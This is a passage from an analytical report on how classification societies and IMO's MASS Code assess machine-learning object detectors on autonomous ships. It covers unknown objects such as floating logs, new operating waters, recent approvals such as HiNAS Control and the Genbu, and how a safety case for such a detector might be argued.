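The deployer should monitor for data drift (a change in the input data over time), falling accuracy and use outside the intended domain. Bureau Veritas doesn't prescribe a method or a threshold. One common way to detect drift is to compare the distribution of features such as colour and brightness in recent images with their distribution in the training images.

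Drift monitoring works better for unfamiliar waters than for unknown objects. When a river floods, every frame turns brown and the distribution clearly shifts. A log that stays in view for 20 seconds appears in 300 of the 54,000 frames that a camera records in an hour at 15 frames per second, or about 0.6%. The log fills only a small part of each of those frames, so drift monitoring would almost certainly miss it.

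Bureau Veritas may require a new assessment of risk, bias and impact when a system enters a new operational environment or its performance falls significantly. A change that affects the operational context should lead to a new approval. For a ferry with one named route in its documents, a second route would clearly be such a change. The sample envelope, however, covers ports, busy routes and international waters in general. A ship with that description could move from Koper to Singapore without any change to its documents, although WaSR missed far more obstacles in Singapore than in Slovenia. The clause therefore offers more protection when the deployer describes the waters narrowly at the start.

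An updated model should go through data checks, evaluation and validation again. In a sample maintenance report, the team retrains a detector because operators said it was poor at finding small vessels at night and in moderate fog. Such feedback is valuable, but it includes only the misses that someone noticed, and a crew that relies on the detector for its lookout will notice fewer of them.

### DNV's notations, guideline and recommended practices

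DNV bases the AROS notations on functional requirements, which set out what a ship's systems must achieve and leave the choice of equipment to the designer. The notations cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. Each one shows how much the system does by itself and where the people in control are. A ship with AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), for example, has decision support for navigation on some parts of a voyage and supervised autonomy on others, with control shared between ship and shore.

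The same detector needs stronger evidence for supervised autonomy than for decision support. If it misses a floating log under decision support, an officer is still navigating and may see the log. Under supervised autonomy, the ship continues on its course unless the supervisor notices the miss in time.

DNV's guideline CG-0264 is the baseline for the notations and is also guidance for makers who want approval for a single system. DNV based it on an IMO circular about approving alternatives to existing rules, and uses it in agreement with the flag state. The applicant must show that the vessel is at least as safe as a conventional one, and DNV checks the case as a third party. DNV says that the notations combine the guideline's risk assessment with functional requirements, and that the approach is deliberately flexible.

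For a detector, the case would start from a hazard such as "the ship strikes a floating log". The applicant would estimate how likely and how serious it is, describe the measures that reduce the risk and provide evidence that they work. The society has a reason to ask for a test with logs if the assessment includes them, but a flexible process may not require anyone to consider logs if nobody thinks of them. The comparison with a conventional ship also requires an estimate of how often a human lookout misses a log.

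DNV says CG-0264 covers navigation functions, modes of operation, remote control centres and connectivity, among other subjects. The document's public overview doesn't specify the objects a ship must detect, the test data an applicant needs, a minimum detection rate or what a detector should do outside its operational design domain.

The two recommended practices deal with AI directly. RP-0665 covers the assurance of machine learning applications, and RP-0671 covers that of AI-enabled systems. RP-0671's wider scope matters because NI692 leaves out the integration of learned systems into larger ones.

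### Documents from other societies

Other societies have published documents on autonomous ships, mostly before the main maritime benchmarks appeared. Lloyd's Register issued a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, and China Classification Society issued guidelines for autonomous cargo ships in 2018. ClassNK in Japan issued guidelines on automated and autonomous operation in 2020, and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) issued a guide to autonomous and remote control functions in 2021. The Korean Register also has guidance for autonomous ships.

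These titles refer to ships and their functions, not to learned components. A title doesn't show how closely a society examines a detector, and later editions may add requirements. An owner comparing societies would benefit from asking each one whether it expects detectors to be tested on objects outside their training classes, and whether a new port requires a new assessment.

All seven societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members build its unified requirements into their own rules. Unified requirement E22 covers computer-based systems on ships, and IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists it among the standards for software quality. Good software practice prevents many faults, such as crashes and untested updates, but a detector can run as designed and still miss floating logs because its training data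 didn't adequately cover them.

### Detecting objects under the MASS Code

The Code covers cargo ships within the scope of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. It applies even if only one function is autonomous and a crew handles everything else. It does not cover passenger ferries such as Bastø VI or government vessels on non-commercial service, such as the research vessel in the Lake Erie collision. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable.

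Under IMO's broad requirement for perception, an autonomous navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", which includes monitoring all the information necessary for safe navigation, analysing the current situation and predicting how it will develop. IMO doesn't specify types of object, minimum sizes, distances or detection rates. It aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and leaves the evaluation criteria to an agreement between the applicant and the flag state. One flag state could therefore require a test of whether a ship's system detects kayaks, while another accepts a less demanding test.

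The system must also support action under the COLREGs to avoid collisions with ships, contact with fixed objects and groundings. A separate chapter on rescue requires a plan that enables the ship's master to assist people in distress, and rescue equipment that works without a crew on board. It does not require a detector to recognise a person in the water, though equipment for lifting a swimmer on board is of little use if the detector classifies the swimmer as a buoy and the ship sails past.

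An annex is more relevant to unknown objects. Under it, the applicant should submit a verification and validation plan that considers, among other things, "incorrect and unexpected inputs". IMO doesn't define these inputs or give unfamiliar objects as an example, but a flag state could reasonably include them. Simulation may form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests.

### Leaving the operational envelope

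Like NI692, the MASS Code distinguishes an ODD from an operational envelope. In the Code, each system has its own ODD, while the envelope describes what the whole ship can handle. Suppose a camera detector needs two nautical miles of visibility and fog closes in:

1. The detector should recognise that it no longer meets its ODD, and the ship should alert the people in charge.
2. If radar and a lower speed are enough for safe navigation, the ship is still within its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state.
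3. If the radar then fails, the ship may leave its envelope. It must enter a fallback state that the designers defined in advance, such as holding position, and notify the crew or remote operators.
4. If the fallback doesn't work, contingency plans take over.

The designers must assess the risks of each fallback state, and the response should be testable. A ship may need several fallback states, because stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel.

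A log in clear weather triggers none of this. A developer could try to cover it by defining the ODD in terms of objects, for instance "waters containing only vessels, buoys and kayaks". Under the Code, the system should then be able to detect when that condition no longer holds, so it would have to notice the log. In effect, the ODD clause would require open-set detection. Without a working open-set method, such a limit would mainly protect the developer after an accident. IMO doesn't ask developers to write their ODDs this way.

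New waters fit the scheme better, because the geographic area is part of the envelope. If an owner changes the concept of operations to include another region, the affected part of the risk assessment should be repeated, and the flag state may decide how much work this takes. As with NI692, describing the area broadly at the start weakens the requirement.

Under the Code, ships should also help investigators by keeping data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions where applicable. IMO doesn't explicitly require ships to store the camera images that a detector processed, though investigators would need them to attribute an accident to an unknown object.

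### From voluntary to mandatory

IMO (2026) announced the adoption of the Code on 21 May 2026 and invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July. The timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* leads to a mandatory version:

- In December 2026, a working group is due to start on a framework for an "experience-building phase".
- In 2028, IMO plans to develop the mandatory code from the present one and the experience gained with it.
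- By 1 July 2030, it expects to adopt the mandatory code.
- On 1 January 2032, that code is due to enter into force.

During the experience-building phase, IMO plans to collect data and publish four summaries and a comprehensive report. What the data show about detectors will depend on the reporting template, which governments have yet to agree on. Accident reports alone would have the same weakness as existing accident records. If ships also reported hours of operation, encounters with small craft, and objects that the crew saw but the detector missed, the phase could gather data on thousands of encounters, which a single trial can't provide.

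The table compares NI692 with the MASS Code and with DNV's public overview of AROS and CG-0264.

| Document | Unknown objects | New waters | Uncertainty | Monitoring in service | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI692 (Bureau Veritas) | Defines OOD input; no specific test of whether the detector notices unknown objects | Possible reassessment; new approval if the operational context changes | Evaluation of confidence; no calibration measure named | Data drift, accuracy and use outside the intended domain | Sample values only, including 0.80 for OOD accuracy |
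| MASS Code (IMO) | No object types; test plan should consider unexpected inputs | Area belongs to the envelope; changes to the concept of operations require a new risk assessment | No measure for detectors | Alerts on leaving the ODD, data logs and regular surveys | None for detection |
| AROS and CG-0264, public overview (DNV) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

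## What the approvals granted so far have tested

Bureau Veritas's note on machine learning and IMO's MASS Code set no minimum detection rate for real ships, so the value of an approval depends on what the classification society examined. Five approvals from 2026 cover systems that monitor a ship's surroundings or help steer it. These approvals range from an early design to a working container ship.

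### What each kind of approval covers

The earliest approval is an approval in principle, which ClassNK (2022) issues at the basic design stage or before, after reviewing the design against existing conventions and class rules. A developer can obtain it without a finished product, so it shows that the plan is sound but not that the detector works.

Technology qualification is for technology that existing rules can't properly address. The classification society identifies the risks the novelty creates, reviews the measures against them and confirms that the technology works reliably within a defined scope. According to Bureau Veritas' *NI525 Risk-based qualification of new technology*, the process should show, among other things, that the technology meets its designer's specifications. If those specifications cover only ships longer than 20 metres, a detector could qualify even if it can't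 detect kayaks.

Type approval covers a product that many ships will carry. Under the terms of Lloyd's Register (2026), it certifies that a prototype meets the design criteria for a specified use, and it doesn't extend to other uses or to products that differ from the prototype.

A class notation belongs to a single ship and covers the system as installed there, at a stated degree of autonomy.

In general, the other three approvals rest on stronger evidence than an approval in principle, but those three can't be ranked in a single order. Type approval covers more ships than a technology qualification, though a qualification may involve examining the neural network more closely. None of them is permission to sail because, as DNV points out, flag and coastal states hold the final responsibility.

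| System and approval | What the society assessed | Role left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Orca AI's perception: technology qualification, ClassNK | Detection and tracking as input to an autonomous navigation system | Crew supervises the navigation system |
| Container ship Genbu: class notation, ClassNK | The ship's autonomous navigation system | Crew monitors and can take control |
| Avikus HiNAS Control: type approval, DNV | Collision avoidance, alarms, display and ship control | Officer navigates with decision support |
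| Greenroom GAMA: approval in principle, Bureau Veritas | Design principles | Operators on board or ashore |
| ST Engineering AUTONOMAST: approval in principle, DNV | Feasibility of the design, including fallback and fault management | Operators supervise remotely |

None of the five announcements contains a detection rate for any object, so none has a result for unknown objects or new waters. The societies' files may contain such figures, but outsiders haven't seen them.

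### Orca AI's cameras and the Genbu

ClassNK's qualification of Orca AI's system is the most relevant of the five approvals because it concerns perception. According to Orca AI (2026), three camera units give a full view around the ship and send data on tracked objects to the navigation software. The company worked with ClassNK on perception accuracy, sensor fusion and benchmarking, and says the qualification confirms that its system meets the performance requirements for autonomous navigation.

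The announcement doesn't state those requirements. A requirement to find 99% of merchant ships at two nautical miles would be very different from one to find 99% of kayaks at 300 metres. The announcement also describes the system as part of a project for navigation "in Japanese waters", which leaves open how the detector would perform elsewhere.

ClassNK has published more about its methods for another component, ARS, software that predicts how nearby ships will move and plans a route around them. To qualify it, ClassNK (2025) evaluated what was new, assessed the risks, ran simulation tests and validated the results. Simulation suits planning software because it can work from a list of ship positions. A detector works from images, so its test results depend on which waters and objects those images show.

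The 134-metre Genbu is the flagship of the same project. ClassNK (2026) gave it the notation AUTO-Nav2(All) after examining its navigation system against the society's guidelines. "Nav" stands for navigation, and "2" for conditional autonomy, in which a person monitors the system. "All" refers to every phase of a voyage, from berth to berth, not to all waters or all objects. The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (2026) calls this a "full autonomous notation", which overstates the system's autonomy. Riviera Maritime Media's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* (2026) explains that the crew can take control if there are problems.

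### HiNAS Control's route to type approval

HiNAS Control combines perception, decision-making and control. DNV approved it in stages, which shows how a design assessment can lead to type approval:

- DNV (2023) issued a design verification report based on risk assessments and relevant standards.
- DNV's *SMM 2024* (2024) announced the start of the test phase.
- In June 2025, according to Avikus (2025), DNV certified that the design followed its guidance on decision support, collision avoidance and navigation.
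- Type approval followed in 2026.

In its announcement, Avikus says that DNV evaluated collision avoidance under the COLREGs and verified the system's alarms, navigation display and control of the ship. Avikus doesn't mention a separate test of the detector, though DNV may have done one. A collision avoidance test can start with the other vessel's position already known, in which case even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the cameras can find a log.

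### Two approvals of designs

Bureau Veritas describes its approval of GAMA, software for converting vessels to autonomous operation, as a "design-level assessment" within a defined scope. The assessment confirmed that the overall design principles agree with Bureau Veritas's rules for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. An approval in principle is weak support for the claim of "proven and validated solutions" that Greenroom's chief operating officer makes in the same release.

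The AUTONOMAST approval concerns a kit that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, reports the maker's announcement that DNV assessed navigation and safety functions, including remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault management, and found no significant technical barriers. The scope is consistent with DNV's description of what a planned approval for another builder, Fassmer, would cover under the AROS notation. Ozberk cautions against reading the result as permission for every vessel and mission.

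The maker's uncrewed vessels had also reportedly logged more than 10,000 hours in the Singapore Straits by 2024. Those hours are useful experience of heavy traffic, but they come from one area, and without a count of the objects the vessels missed, they don't give a detection rate.

### One product on many ships

Type approval works well for equipment that behaves the same everywhere. A laboratory can reproduce the heat, vibration and salt spray that a display will be exposed to on any ship, but not every harbour where a camera will be used. Avikus says ships can now install HiNAS Control "without additional verification", and that it has received more than 500 orders.

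If a detector performs badly in 10% of ports and the approval tests cover five ports chosen at random, the chance that none of the five is a bad one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the detector would probably pass. If 500 ships then carry it and each visits 20 ports at random, about 440 of them (88%, from 1 − 0.9²⁰) will call at one or more of the bad ports. Ships with the same software will also tend to make the same mistake there, whereas human lookouts would make different ones.

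The usual terms of type approval don't address changes in a ship's surroundings. A certificate that DNV (2025) issued for unrelated Kongsberg equipment allows installation on all ships that DNV classes. A significant change in the design may invalidate the certificate, but it has no term about a change in the surroundings. Its expiry date doesn't affect equipment already installed. If the approval for HiNAS Control has similar terms, its detector could stay approved for years while the traffic around the ship changes.

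The rule on design changes can hinder improvements, because a maker that retrains its network to correct a weakness in one port may have to reopen an approval that covers hundreds of ships.

A narrower certificate would help. Type approval applies to a specified use, so a classification society could approve the alarms, display and controls for all ships, but the detector only for listed waters and camera heights. If a ship began trading in other waters, the detector would need a local test before the crew relied on it.

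### When a crew still keeps watch

Makers and classification societies can reasonably reply that HiNAS Control is a decision-support system, so an officer is still responsible for the lookout. If the detector misses a log, the ship is no worse off than one without a detector, as long as the officer looks just as carefully.

How much that condition matters depends on the object. Let m be the share of objects the crew misses without the system, m′ the share it misses with the system on board, and d the share the detector misses. If the two miss objects independently, the system makes the ship safer when

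d × m′ < m

Suppose the crew alone misses one kayak in 200 (0.5%) and the detector misses one in five. The crew's miss rate could then rise to 2.5% before the system made the ship less safe. Now suppose the crew alone also misses 0.5% of logs, but the detector misses 95% of them because nobody labelled any in its training data. The crew's miss rate could then rise only to about 0.53%, so almost any loss of attention would make the ship less safe. The reply is therefore much stronger for known classes than for unknown objects.

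Crews may well look less carefully, since makers offer these systems partly to reduce work. NYK (2025) says that a system from the programme behind the Genbu helps navigators gather information and analyse the situation, which are both part of keeping a lookout. But a less tired officer may notice more, so the net effect needs measuring.

The reply is weaker when the system steers and the crew only monitors it, as on the Genbu. In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) warn that an operator can't be expected to stay alert enough during automatic operation to recognise quickly when to take over. The system therefore has to alert the crew, but it can't alert them to a floating log it hasn't detected.

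A vessel with no lookout on board, such as one converted with AUTONOMAST, loses the protection that a human watch provides. Remote operators can help, but they may depend on the same cameras as the detector and on the detector to direct their attention. An owner who reduces the watch on a crewed ship because of the system gives up the same protection, even if the approval still describes the system as decision support.

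### The criticism that guidance doesn't explain how to verify AI

In 2022, Murray and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the manufacturer Kongsberg Seatex found that guidelines for autonomous ships didn't address AI in detail. The usual approval process aims to show that a system can handle every relevant situation. Developers can measure a learned detector's performance on the kinds of data it was trained on, but Murray and colleagues consider it infeasible to guarantee its performance in all possible situations. They also list 17 practical problems, including the lack of standard metrics and an agreed set of maritime object classes.

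One recommendation is to restrict the conditions in which the system may operate and hand control to a person when the model is uncertain. Approval would then depend less on high accuracy everywhere and more on the system's ability to detect when it is outside its limits. This is sensible for fog or an unfamiliar harbour, but it doesn't help when the detector confidently labels a log "boat" or misses it entirely.

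Fraunhofer CML, a German centre for maritime logistics, studied the same problem with the maritime agency BSH. Stach, Koch and colleagues summarised the work in *VerifAI* (2024), concluding that no suitable audit procedure existed and that safety therefore depended on the manufacturers. They found that all 18 products they examined used ordinary colour cameras, which had no standard for exchanging data, unlike radar and AIS.

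Their proposed audit treats the network as a black box and asks whether it works, not how:

1. The maker divides the system into components, describes the inputs and outputs of each, and defines its ODD, the metrics and the success criteria.
2. The authority checks that these descriptions are complete.
3. It obtains test data that the maker didn't use in development, by recording, altering or generating them, and scores each component.
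4. It decides what will trigger another audit, such as a software update or a change in the environment.

The third step is the most valuable, because the maker can't tune a detector to images it has never had. But the authority chooses its test data based on the maker's description of the inputs, so if that description lists only ships and buoys, the test may contain nothing else. Generated images don't solve this by themselves. The full study, *VerifAI* by Koch, Stach and colleagues, includes artificial images made from the prompt "fleet of ships on the horizon during a storm", and a generator is unlikely to add a floating log if the prompt doesn't mention one.

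Documents from 2025 and 2026 address part of the criticism. NI692 is specific to machine learning, and the MASS Code's fallback states and ODD alerts resemble what Murray and colleagues proposed. However, neither document sets fixed criteria for detection. NI692 leaves the tests to the provider and deployer, and doesn't adopt the German proposal that the authority obtain its own data.

DNV's own specialists, Vogler, Sames and colleagues, write that autonomous ships still lack detailed guidance and standardised ways to verify their functions, and that case-by-case qualification has led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety requires. They present AROS as a way to help close this gap.

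The approvals don't seem to be based on the newer documents yet. DNV assessed the HiNAS Control design against the 2021 edition of CG-0264, one of the guidelines that Murray and colleagues had in mind. For GAMA, Bureau Veritas used NI641, its general guidelines for autonomous shipping, and its announcement doesn't mention NI692. The societies may have asked for more evidence than these documents require, but the announcements don't show this.

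### A safety argument a developer could offer

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) suggest building the AI part of a ship's safety case on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard sets safety integrity levels (SILs), and higher levels require more evidence.

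The standard was written mainly for predictable systems, so Barker and colleagues add a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, that extends it to AI. The report's level A1 permits automated decisions, while level A2 is for safety systems in which the AI can't make them. Learned perception typically falls into the report's class for technology that existing standards can't fully assess but that extra methods can make acceptable. For each stage, from collecting data to producing an output, the developer states the desired properties, the methods for checking them and the acceptance criteria.

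For a detector that replaces the lookout on a fixed route, the argument could have four parts:

1. Listed objects. The developer names each type of object, its smallest size and the distance at which the detector must find it, and reports a miss rate for each type.
2. Tested waters. The developer names the ports, seasons and camera heights covered, using voyages kept out of training.
3. A monitor. A separate function checks for unfamiliar scenes and objects.
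4. A safe fallback. When the monitor raises an alarm, the ship slows down, holds position or hands over to a person who has time to act.

IEC 61508 gives an idea of how demanding the first part is. At its lowest level, SIL 1, a function in frequent use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If a ship is on course to hit a kayak once every 1,000 hours, and nobody else is watching, the detector must miss fewer than one in 100 of these kayaks. Showing this takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. If such kayaks appear every 100 hours, the limit is one in 1,000, and the developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

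The second part is easier to enforce because software can track the ship's position and warn the operator when the ship leaves the tested area. MarineLink's *Austal Receives AiP for Autonomy Controller* (2025) describes a controller, approved in principle by DNV, that checks whether a vessel is still within its ODD and operational envelope. Such a check can cover position, visibility and equipment faults, but not drifting logs.

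The third part is the weakest link. Let u be the share of unlisted objects in the ship's path that the detector or the monitor notices in time, and f the share of those cases in which the fallback works. The share that the ship fails to avoid is

1 − u × f

With u = 40% and f = 95%, the ship fails to avoid 62% of unlisted objects. A perfect fallback lowers this only to 60%, whereas raising u to 80% lowers it to 24%. Thorough tests of fallback and operator takeover therefore can't make up for a monitor that detects too few of these objects.

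The value of u is also hard to establish. A developer can measure it on kayaks left out of training, but the result may not hold for logs. The scores that Awais and colleagues tested similarly worked for some left-out ship classes and not for others. A monitor that uses the detector's features may miss the same objects as the detector, so a monitor based on a different sensor would provide stronger evidence.

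The developer shouldn't choose the test objects alone. An outside tester could draw them at random from what harbour crews pull out of the water on that route, and keep the selection secret until the trial. The result would apply only to the kinds of debris those crews collect, which might never include a tree trunk that sinks just below the surface.
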